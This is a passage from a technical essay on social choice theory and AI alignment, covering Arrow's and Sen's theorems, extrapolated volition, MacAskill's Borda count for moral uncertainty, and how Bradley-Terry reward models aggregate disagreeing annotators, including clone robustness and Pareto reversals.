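Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from social choice theory. He considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model on the results. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can aggregate this feedback while respecting democratic norms, and from a theorem by Amartya Sen that training on it cannot align an AI with everyone. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also invokes Arrow, and describes humanity as a system of competing objectives without a coherent global utility function.

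Arrow's theorem applies only if all of its premises hold, and a developer can reject any of them.

| Premise | A way to give it up | What difficulty remains |
|---|---|---|
| People may rank the outputs in any way. | Consult people only on questions where their opinions lie along a line. | Few open-ended requests are like this. |
| The rule receives only rankings. | Collect utilities that are comparable between people. | Somebody has to supply the common scale. |
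| The result is a complete and transitive ranking. | Accept a relation that leaves some pairs unranked. | If independence stays, some group may hold a veto. The outputs may also lack a number each. |
| Unanimous preferences prevail. | Let society tie two outputs when everyone prefers one of them. | This helps little unless independence weakens too, and it can produce many ties. |
| Only people's order of two outputs affects society's order of them. | Let the gap between ranks count. | Near-copies of an output can change the result. |
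| Nobody is a dictator. | Follow one person's preferences. | The AI serves one person. |

Of these options, rejecting independence seems to give up the least, since the main arguments for independence support only weaker conditions. Rejecting it also addresses Mishra's complaint about uniqueness. Arrow's theorem implies that no rule meets all the conditions, not that too many do. If modified independence replaces independence and there are at least four outputs, the Borda count is the only rule that meets the conditions in Gendler's theorem.

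Mishra introduces the problem with an example in which 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins under plurality rule, with 45% of first places, and majority rule picks no winner because the majorities form a cycle. Mishra instead writes that plurality rule selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. He is still right that rules can disagree, since instant-runoff voting selects output 1. Two developers with identical feedback could therefore build differently aligned models, so he wants them to disclose their voting rules.

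Sen's theorem is harder to avoid because, as Mishra notes, it uses neither independence nor transitivity. It shows that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting at least two people each decide one private matter. In Sen's story, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

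Prude should be free not to read the book, so society should rank nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Lewd should be free to read it, so society should rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Any choice therefore overrides one man's freedom or goes against their unanimous preference.

Mishra's version of the story does not contain this conflict. Two people rank three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One person ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Both prefer 3 to 1, which rules out output 1. If the second person has the right to decide between 2 and 3, their preference for 2 rules out output 3. Output 2 remains and can be chosen without violating any condition.

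The example can be repaired, but it shows that Sen's theorem is much weaker than Mishra's claim that any AI trained on human feedback "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen proved that a conflict arises for *some* combination of preferences, and only when people care what others do in private. A chatbot that answers each user separately can let Lewd have the book and Prude abstain, but this ignores that both would rather Prude read it than Lewd. Its designers therefore have to decide which preferences about other people's business should count.

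Mishra recommends building separate systems for groups with shared values. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who split up and go to different restaurants. They add that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that several AIs with different goals could come into conflict.

### The debate over extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as an AI's objective. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people were better informed and had thought longer. If people would still disagree, the AI would have to aggregate their differing wishes.

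*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, posted anonymously on the forum LessWrong in March 2013, raised Arrow's theorem against this idea. The author also cited Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem, which extends Arrow's result from rankings to utilities if the aggregation rule is continuous. The author concluded that the AI would have to model human preferences without a continuity axiom, which would rule out von Neumann–Morgenstern theory.

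Two different axioms called continuity are easy to confuse. Kalai and Schmeidler require that small changes in people's utilities cause only small changes in society's. The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom concerns how one person ranks lotteries, and dropping it from the model of people would not avoid Kalai and Schmeidler's impossibility theorem.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if one simply added everyone's utilities. The author at first answered only that the sum must fail one of Arrow's criteria. A commenter, Qiaochu_Yuan, identified the criterion as independence. If the AI first puts each person's utilities on a common scale, the sum has no dictator but fails independence, because leaving out some outcomes changes the scale, as in the kindergarten example.

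Adding raw utilities without rescaling avoids the failure, but Kalai and Schmeidler's framework excludes this because it treats the unit of each person's utility as meaningless. Treating the units as meaningful raises the problem of *utility monsters*, people whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. Another commenter, gwern, added that people would then have a strong incentive to become utility monsters.

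Yudkowsky did not think failing independence was a serious fault. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money and can pay to bring about or prevent outcomes. Removing an outcome that was not going to happen anyway could change what someone has to pay to block it, and he thought it morally should. Few people will have firm intuitions about such an auction, but his point resembles Pearce's, that preferences about unchosen outcomes can be evidence of what is at stake.

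Qiaochu_Yuan also suggested that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant than Arrow's. Alex Mennen's *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes that case by putting the AI in society's place in the theorem. He also assumes that everyone has the same preference on at least one pair of choices. Any objective other than a weighted sum of people's utilities could then lead the AI to a choice that everyone considers worse. Mennen therefore argues against adding a separate term for equality, since people's dislike of risk already favours equal outcomes and an extra term could make the AI defy a unanimous preference. In the coin toss for fruit, for example, a rule based only on the worse-off person rejects a toss that both people want.

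Commenters questioned the theorem's assumptions rather than its mathematics. Real people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though one commenter replied that their extrapolated preferences presumably would not. The theorem also assumes a fixed population, but a powerful AI could create or modify people.

The best objection concerns fairness. Suppose one agent wants most of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. If they fought over it, each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither worse off than a fight would must prefer an even lottery between paperclips and staples to the certainty of either one, which the axioms forbid. One answer was to toss a coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner. But such an AI would not represent what the two agents want together, as the critic replied, and they would have had to agree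 on the coin toss without its help.

So extrapolated volition can have a coherent objective without a dictator, but how to set the weights remains unsolved. When someone raised utility monsters, Mennen answered that one can multiply a monster's utility by a small coefficient. That is true, but the theorem doesn't determine the coefficient.

### People, principles and moral theories as voters

The voters in Arrow's framework need not be people. *Constitutional AI* trains a model on a written list of principles, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating each principle as a voter that ranks the model's outputs. In one design, people would justify their rankings by citing principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle separately, then learn to combine the ratings.

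This changes the case for several conditions. A principle cannot misreport its ranking strategically, so the Borda count's vulnerability to such misreporting no longer matters. Treating all principles equally is much less appealing, because avoiding serious harm may deserve more weight than keeping a pleasant tone. Independence may be more attractive here than in elections, since Patty and Penn found it compelling for decisions that weigh several criteria.

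People still have to write the principles. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself the result of aggregation, and that someone must use discretion when its principles conflict. Under the Borda count, an idea stated twice in the constitution gets two votes, so whoever drafts the constitution also decides how much weight each idea gets.

Weights that vary with the issue let the best-informed voters count for more, but they can also overturn a unanimous preference, as a commenter on Mennen's post showed. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. If Alice's opinion counts double on breast cancer and Bob's counts double on prostate cancer, the prostate cure scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure 30 + 150 = 180, though both people prefer the breast cure. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves a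 related result about moral theories, that some methods violate a weak Pareto principle because they adjust the credence in each theory to the context.

#### MacAskill's Borda count

Moral theories can be treated as voters when someone is unsure which theory is true. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks such a person should weight each theory by their credence in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be right. If theories assign comparable amounts of value, the person can average the amounts. MacAskill recommends the Borda count for theories that only rank options, with each theory's points multiplied by its credence. The third chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), his book with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is based on his article about this.

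His main reason, as he explains in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, is a condition he calls *Updating Consistency*. Becoming more confident in a theory should not make the resulting order of options worse by that theory's lights. Instant-runoff voting can violate this:

| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | b, c, a | 32% | 29% |
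| 3 | c, a, b | 38% | 35% |

Before the change, instant-runoff voting eliminates a and selects b. Afterwards it eliminates b and selects c, which theory 1 ranks last, even though only theory 1 has gained credence. Under the Borda count, c wins before the change and a wins after it. Extra credence in theory 1 adds weight to the gaps between options in its ranking, so it cannot lower an option relative to one that theory 1 ranks below it.

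The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, raised the problem of clones, quoting MacAskill's remark that the Borda count is "extremely sensitive to how one individuates options". MacAskill's answer is to give each option a size, or *measure*. An option's score from a theory is the total measure of the options below it minus that of the options above it. Splitting one option into two divides its measure between them, so the scores of all other options stay the same.

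This works fully only if the theories are indifferent between the copies. In the five-person example, with five equally credible theories in place of the people, three favour x over y and two favour y over x, so x scores 1 and y scores −1. Suppose y is split into y and a slightly worse copy z, each with half the original measure. If all five theories rank z just below y, x still scores 1, but y rises to 1.5 and wins. Measures still limit the damage, because a set of copies never has more total measure than the original. With ordinary Borda points, y's lead could grow without bound as more copies were added.

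Critics doubt that a suitable measure exists, because any natural way of assigning sizes to options may depend on morally irrelevant physical details. They also object that the Borda count treats a theory that only ranks options as if the steps between them were equal. This is Maskin's problem again, but his averaging argument helps less here, because a moral theory that only ranks options has no hidden utilities for the ranks to estimate. And if some options are incomparable under a theory, the Borda count has no complete ranking to score.

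In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects that the Borda count and several rival methods can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to *every* theory. Suppose, for example, that there are three equally credible theories and three separate offers. Each offer is a small gain according to two of the theories and a serious wrong according to the third, which is a different theory each time. The Borda count favours accepting every offer by two to one. If one serious wrong outweighs two small gains according to each theory, refusing all three offers would have been better according to all of them.

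The obvious defence is to rank whole plans instead of single choices. All three theories then rank refusing everything above accepting everything, and the Borda count, which respects unanimity, does the same. But the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of choices, and Borda scores depend on which plans are listed.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) treats moral theories as voters within an AI agent. Each theory's influence is proportional to its credence, regardless of the scale on which it measures value. The paper notes that Arrow's theorem applies here too, so a deterministic voting rule that satisfies Pareto and independence lets one theory dictate the outcome. Random voting might avoid this, but it has significant problems of its own.

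### Whether preferences can stand in for values

All these proposals assume that each voter can supply a ranking or utilities, and that these capture what matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects both assumptions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first object that preferences may be incomplete, and they cite experiments that found this in practice. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither, yet not find the two equally good. One sign of this is that adding a small bonus to one option would not settle the choice, as it would if the options were equally good. A utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, because one of two numbers is always larger unless they are equal.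 A rule also cannot count the places between two options that a person has not ordered.

They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking leaves out the information needed to extend it to new cases. Two people can rank the same outputs identically, one favoring the top output because it is honest and the other because it is polite. Their rankings will diverge when an honest but rude output is added.

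Even accurate preferences can be the wrong basis for an AI's objective. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers is a sensible way to estimate users' enjoyment, but not to judge what the model should do all things considered. For that judgment, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators do not notice a certain kind of demeaning content, counting all annotators' judgments equally will teach a model to produce it.

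They would rather align each AI system with standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. When two options are incomparable, such an assistant would help the user choose rather than pretend to know which is better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A full list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and would give almost no guidance in a new situation. They treat utilities as approximations, which may be good enough for a narrow task.

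A defender of aggregation can add that people will also disagree about the standards for a good assistant. They could negotiate, but the result depends on what happens if the talks fail, which can favour whoever is already powerful. If they vote instead, they need a voting rule, and Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of standards as well as rankings of outputs.

Incompleteness undermines the Borda count and relative utilitarianism, which must fill in the missing comparisons. It is a less serious problem for rules based on majorities, which can leave a person out of any comparison that the person doesn't make. A system can also act on one of several undefeated options without treating that option as the best.

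### Outcomes nobody has ranked

No group of annotators can rank every response to every prompt. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models this limitation with a large, possibly infinite, set of issues, each with N possible outcomes. A prompt with N candidate responses would be one issue. The aggregation rule takes as input only a random sample, in which each item is one person's ranking of the outcomes on one issue. It must produce a ranking for every issue, including those that nobody in the sample ranked.

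This is possible because the rule chooses from a limited *candidate space*, such as the set of behaviours a given language model can learn, rather than from every combination of rankings. If a model cannot treat two similar prompts in unrelated ways, judgments about one carry information about the other.

With two outcomes per issue, the majority-vote mechanism picks the candidate that agrees with the largest share of the sample. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's rate of agreement in the sample is within ε of its rate in the population, provided that the sample size |S| satisfies

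|S| ≥ (c/ε²) · V · (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

Here c is a constant and V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of issues on which every possible combination of answers is given by at least one candidate. The chosen candidate's rate of agreement with the population is then within 2ε of the best candidate's. Halving ε takes somewhat more than four times as many judgments. A more flexible model also needs more judgments, because it can fit the quirks of the sample.

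For more than two outcomes, Qiu uses *scoring mechanisms*, which score how well a candidate's ranking matches each sampled ranking and pick the candidate with the highest average score. If the score is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, the mechanism is the Kemeny rule. If the score multiplies each outcome's Borda points in the two rankings and adds up the products, the mechanism is the Borda count, provided the candidate space contains every ranking. The Borda count can therefore extend to issues that nobody in the sample has ranked, with a guarantee about the average error.

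Sampling does not remove Arrow's problem, however. If there are at least three outcomes and the candidate space contains every combination of rankings, no mechanism can satisfy probabilistic versions of Pareto and independence and also settle on a definite order for any two outcomes on which the population is not evenly split. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with a single ranking, and treats the blocs as Arrow's voters. It does not need to assume that there is no dictator, because a rule based only on anonymous samples cannot favour anyone.

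Limits on the candidate space can remove the impossibility. Qiu calls an order of two outcomes *privileged* if the system can always switch to it from the reverse order without changing anything else. The impossibility holds whenever three or more outcomes of some issue form a cycle of privileged orders. For any pattern of privileged orders without such a cycle, there is at least one candidate space in which a mechanism satisfies all the axioms. This solution resembles Black's, but it restricts what the system can output rather than what people can prefer. It is less reassuring than Black's because there is no particular reason to expect a neural network's limits to be fair.

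The guarantee also covers only the average over issues drawn in the same way as the sample, so it provides little assurance about rare or unprecedented situations, where an AI's objective may matter most. It extends judgments to new issues and new people, but each sampled person must still rank all N outcomes of an issue, and a model can produce far more responses to a prompt than anybody could rank.

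One way to value responses that nobody has seen is to describe each response by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that maximising social welfare in this setting is a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. But the right social ranking may not fit the assumption. If people like medium-length answers best, no weighted sum in which length is the only feature can rank those answers above both short and long ones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that even a polynomial function of the features may not represent the ranking a developer wants.

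## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers already combine people's judgments when they train chatbots, usually without choosing a voting rule. They ask annotators to compare responses, then fit a reward model to the comparisons. When annotators disagree, the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule, which in the simplest case is the Borda count.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

A language model generates responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better of two. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

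The fitting step usually relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of picking x over y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

Probability of picking x over y = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the following loss, summed over all comparisons:

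L(r) = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The model assigns each response a single reward, so it treats disagreement among annotators as noise. If half the annotators always prefer x and the other half always prefer y, the data look the same as if every annotator had chosen by tossing a coin.

If the language model could learn any behaviour, the last step would multiply each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescale the results to add up to one. A weaker penalty gives a larger β, and a large β turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. Some developers instead use *direct preference optimisation*, which applies the same loss to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model.

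### Why the reward follows the Borda count

Suppose developers know, for every pair, the share q(x, y) of annotators who prefer x to y, and can give each response any reward they like. Let s(z) be the share of response z among the responses sampled for comparison. The Borda score of x is then the chance that a random annotator prefers x to a randomly sampled response:

B(x) = Σ s(z) q(x, z), summed over all responses z

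A comparison of x with itself counts as half a win. If all responses are equally common in the sample, this score gives the same order as ordinary Borda points.

With full data, the loss becomes

L(r) = −Σ s(x) s(z) q(x, z) log σ(r(x) − r(z)), summed over all x and z

Raising r(x) slightly changes this loss at the rate

s(x) · [Σ s(z) σ(r(x) − r(z)) − B(x)], summed over z

At the minimum, this rate is zero for every response, so

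B(x) = Σ s(z) σ(r(x) − r(z)), summed over z

The left side is how often x actually wins, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts that it wins. The function f(t) = Σ s(z) σ(t − r(z)) is the same for every response and always increases with t. Since B(x) = f(r(x)) for every x, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. If everyone prefers x to every other response, the loss keeps falling as r(x) rises without limit. Adding a small penalty on the squares of the rewards prevents this. When the responses are equally common, the penalty only adds a multiple of r(x) to the right side of the last equation, so the order stays the same.

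Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for B(x) to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed the data came from a Bradley-Terry model. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to reward models and to annotators who disagree.

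### How a third response can decide

Suppose 45% of annotators rank three responses x, c, y and the other 55% rank them y, x, c. These are the preferences in Maskin's scenario 3, with c in place of z. The table shows how often x and y win against each sampled response.

| Compared with | x wins | y wins | Lead of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 55% | −5 points |
| y | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| c | 100% | 55% | +45 points |

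If c makes up a share s of the sampled responses, then

B(x) − B(y) = 0.45s − 0.05(1 − s) = 0.5s − 0.05

This is positive exactly when s is greater than 10%. So x gets the higher reward if c makes up more than a tenth of the sample, and y gets it if c makes up less. How the rest of the sample divides between x and y does not affect which one gets the higher reward.

The fitted ranking also violates Arrow's independence when the sampling stays fixed. If the 45% move c to last place, as in Maskin's scenario 4, x loses its 45-point advantage and y gets the higher reward for every value of s.

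This happens even though the Bradley-Terry model assumes Luce's condition, under which the odds of choosing x over y don't depend on what else is on offer. Luce's condition applies to choices, not to rules for combining them, and these annotators' combined preferences don't fit the model. They prefer y to x by 55 to 45 and y to c by 55 to 45, so the model implies an even split between x and c, yet everyone prefers x to c. No set of rewards can match all three comparisons. If each response makes up a third of the sample, the fitted rewards are about 1.52 for x, 0.99 for y and 0 for c. The model then predicts that 63% of annotators prefer x to y, when only 45% do.

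If all responses are equally common, the fitted ranking satisfies modified independence, as the Borda count does. Otherwise, each annotator's gap between x and y is the total share of the responses ranked between them, plus half the shares of x and y. The shares play the same role as MacAskill's measures of options, except that they come from a sampling procedure that nobody designed to measure options. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that developers may unintentionally change the voting rule by sampling some kinds of response too often, such as long or controversial ones.

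The chapter also states that direct preference optimisation raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score, but the proof supports only the claim that the increases follow the same order as the scores. In the example with equal thirds, the Borda scores of x, y and c are in the ratio 2.1 to 1.7 to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies their probabilities by factors in the ratio 4.6 to 2.7 to 1.

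### Differences the reward model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's identity is one example. They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns to give such information lower scores, although it matters a great deal to low-income students.

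This happens because an annotator's contribution to a response's Borda score is the share of sampled responses she ranks below it, regardless of how much better she finds it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the responses were numbers between 0 and 1. A response below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. For any other response, a hidden coin toss determined whether the utility was twice its number or zero. Every response's average utility therefore equals its number, so the best response is 1. However, the Borda score rises to 0.9 for responses just below 0.8 and then falls to 0.45 at 0.8, because responses of 0.8 or above are among the worst half the time. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda score.

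They also used comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected, half judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one harmful and one safe, to *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content.

| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful response scores higher | Agrees with helpfulness judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
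| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single reward. The researchers scored each response at the first percentile of its range, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and bad by the other. Without this penalty, the same model scored the harmful response higher in 32.1% of cases, which is worse than the standard model. So most of the benefit comes from the cautious scoring, which is a choice about how to aggregate.

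The estimated ranges can also show that annotators used different standards. In one version of the method, the response explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 77% when it was trained on harmlessness alone, and only 53% when it was trained on both combined.

### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often expresses the same answer in many ways. Suppose a sample contains ten versions of x, ten of y and two of c, and annotators don't care which version of an answer they get. Then c makes up 2 of 22 responses, or 9%, and y gets a higher reward than x. One more paraphrase of c raises its share to 3 of 23, or 13%, and x overtakes y. This is the Borda count's weakness to clones, and here it can occur without anyone trying to manipulate the result, since the number of paraphrases depends on how the language model happens to write.

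Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that would rule this out. A fitting procedure is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

- The new response and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

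The definition assumes full data on annotators' preferences before and after a near-duplicate is added. When data are scarce, the near-duplicate can provide information about what people think.

The standard procedure fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues repair it by giving each response a weight w, which is the share of the space of all possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the sample. They then minimise

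−Σ w(x) w(y) q(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The proof for the standard loss carries over, with the weights in place of the sampling shares, so the rewards follow a weighted Borda score.

For example, if three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, while the third response and its copy together weigh 0.42. The closer the copy, the less the other weights change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted procedure is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's opinion changes only gradually with distance.

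Procaccia and colleagues also tried both procedures on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard procedure gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward, but descriptions about art came first when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. The averages hardly changed under the weighted procedure. The experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

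The method requires developers to decide which responses are close together and what the whole space is. The case study measured distance between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, and used a high-dimensional cube as the space. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in the dose may have nearly identical embeddings, although annotators should judge them very differently. The assumption of gradual change excludes such cases.

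A developer can still reverse the ranking of x and y by defining the space differently. In the example, the number of paraphrases of c no longer matters, but x gets the higher reward only if more than 10% of the space is nearest to some version of c.

### Majority-vote labels

Halpern and colleagues note that developers often ask several people to compare the same pair and keep only the majority's answer. This replaces the Borda count with *Copeland's rule*, which ranks alternatives by how many others they beat by a majority.

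This follows from the Borda proof. If the label always matches the population's majority, q(x, y) is 1 when most people prefer x and 0 when most prefer y. The score B(x) is then the share of sampled responses that x beats by a majority, which is its Copeland score if all responses are equally common.

With small panels, the rule lies somewhere in between. In the example with x, y and c, let q be the chance that a panel's majority prefers y to x. The chance that it prefers y to c is also q, because the same 55% hold both preferences. Everyone prefers x to c. The earlier calculation then gives x the higher reward when c's share of the sample is above 2q − 1.

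| Annotators per pair | Chance that the label favours y over x | Share of c above which x leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 10% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 15% |
| 101 | 84.4% | 69% |
| Everyone | 100% | Never |

Under Copeland's rule, a response that beats every other by a majority always gets the highest reward, however the developers sample. Someone who objects to the Borda count for overruling majorities will consider this an improvement. But the rule discards the size of each majority, so it loses the evidence that the 45% strongly oppose y. It also follows from Gendler's theorem that the rule violates modified independence when there are at least four responses.

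Near-duplicates can still change the result when majorities form a cycle. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the three responses tie with one win each. With a second version of b that annotators like exactly as much as the first, a has two wins and comes first.

### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers x to y, then x has higher Borda and Copeland scores than y. Developers can therefore count on rewards to respect unanimous preferences as long as each response's reward can be adjusted independently. But a real reward model computes every reward from the same parameters, which allows it to score responses that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can give x a lower reward than y even when everyone prefers x.

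They studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. An example with two features shows how the reversal comes about:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Response a | 2 | 1 |
| Response b | 1 | 1 |
| Response c | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the annotators want the sum of the features to be high, so they rank a, b, c. The other third want the first feature to be low, so they rank c, b, a. The annotators therefore split two to one on every pair. By symmetry, the best rewards fall by the same amount from a to b as from b to c.

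Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights on the two features. The step from b to a is θ₁, and the step from c to b is θ₁ + θ₂. For these to be equal, θ₂ must be zero. The fitted reward therefore gives no weight to the second feature, even though most annotators value it.

We now add a copy of each response and alter only the copy of c, lowering its first feature very slightly and raising its second by twice as much. Both groups prefer the altered copy to c, because its features have a higher sum and its first feature is lower. If the alteration is small enough, the fitted weights hardly change, so the copy gets a lower reward than c.

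*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains that disagreement limits how large the weights can be. Large weights would make the model very confident about disputed comparisons, and the loss penalises that confidence heavily whichever response the model favours. With the weights limited, the fit favours comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features, so a unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence. In the example, the two responses are nearly identical, so the mistake is tiny. The theorem rules out a guarantee against such mistakes, but it does not show how often serious reversals occur.

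#### Larger reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. They treat written principles as the voters, partly because a few principles are more likely to agree than many annotators are.

Suppose helpfulness has two thirds of the votes and harmlessness one third. In the training data, more helpful responses are also less harmless, and the loss in harmlessness is larger than the gain in helpfulness. A reward that *penalises* both qualities will rank these responses by helpfulness, as the majority wants. But if one response is slightly better than another on both, it gets the lower reward.

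A flexible model could avoid this mistake if some other formula fitted the data equally well. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore place enough responses to rule out every other polynomial up to a given degree. This takes 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of the parameters. The number of responses then grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width.

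So for each fixed model size, some dataset produces a reversal, but larger models need larger datasets. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. Their results are purely mathematical, so they don't show whether companies' reward models make such mistakes.

#### Ways to restore unanimity

With better data, linear rewards can respect every unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by an arrow from one response's features to the other's. It is enough that the arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and that at least two voters want different things. With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the size of the weights and on how closely they point in the direction the voter favours. If the weights conflicted with a unanimous preference,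 turning them would bring them closer to every voter's direction and reduce everyone's loss.

Developers can rescale all the arrows to the same length. Covering all directions equally may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Even then, the fitted reward can conflict with majority preferences that form a consistent ranking.

Another option is to change the rule. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ge and colleagues propose one that fills the ranking from the top. Of the responses that some linear reward could put in each place, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers, and it follows the majority preferences whenever they form a ranking. But *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out that the rule can fail to produce any ranking unless a linear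 reward fits each annotator's own preferences.

That paper, from October 2026, proposes a method that always gives an answer. The method starts by adding a separate correction to each response's linear reward. Suppose responses a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and people rank them b, c, a from best to worst, which no linear reward can match. With a weight of 1 on the feature and a correction of 1.001 for b, the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2, which match that ranking.

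A computer can find the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences and the majority preferences that remain after the method removes cycles. But a correction for one response doesn't help score a new one, so developers can use only the linear part for new responses. The method therefore adds a penalty for every comparison in which the linear part alone falls short of the required difference. With a higher penalty, the linear part reverses fewer preferences, but the corrections are larger.

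The researchers tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each deliberation, five people ranked four statements. Each trial used 500 deliberations (2,000 statements), with 768 features per statement. The table gives the average share of preferences that the linear part reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
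|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Corrections plus charge | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The full method took 722 seconds, while the Bradley-Terry fit took 2,979. It also had the fewest reversals in simulations with 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, and its advantage over Bradley-Terry grew as the voters disagreed more.

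The improvement is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the percentages were measured on the same preferences that the methods were fitted to, and 768 adjustable weights are a lot for 500 sets of four statements, so the percentages don't show how well the rewards would rank new statements. Second, in the majority column, every case where Bradley-Terry overrules a majority counts against it, although the Borda count does this by design when a minority seems to care more. The column for unanimous preferences is a fairer test because the Borda count never reverses them, and the difference in that column is less than two percentage points.

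### Annotators who misreport

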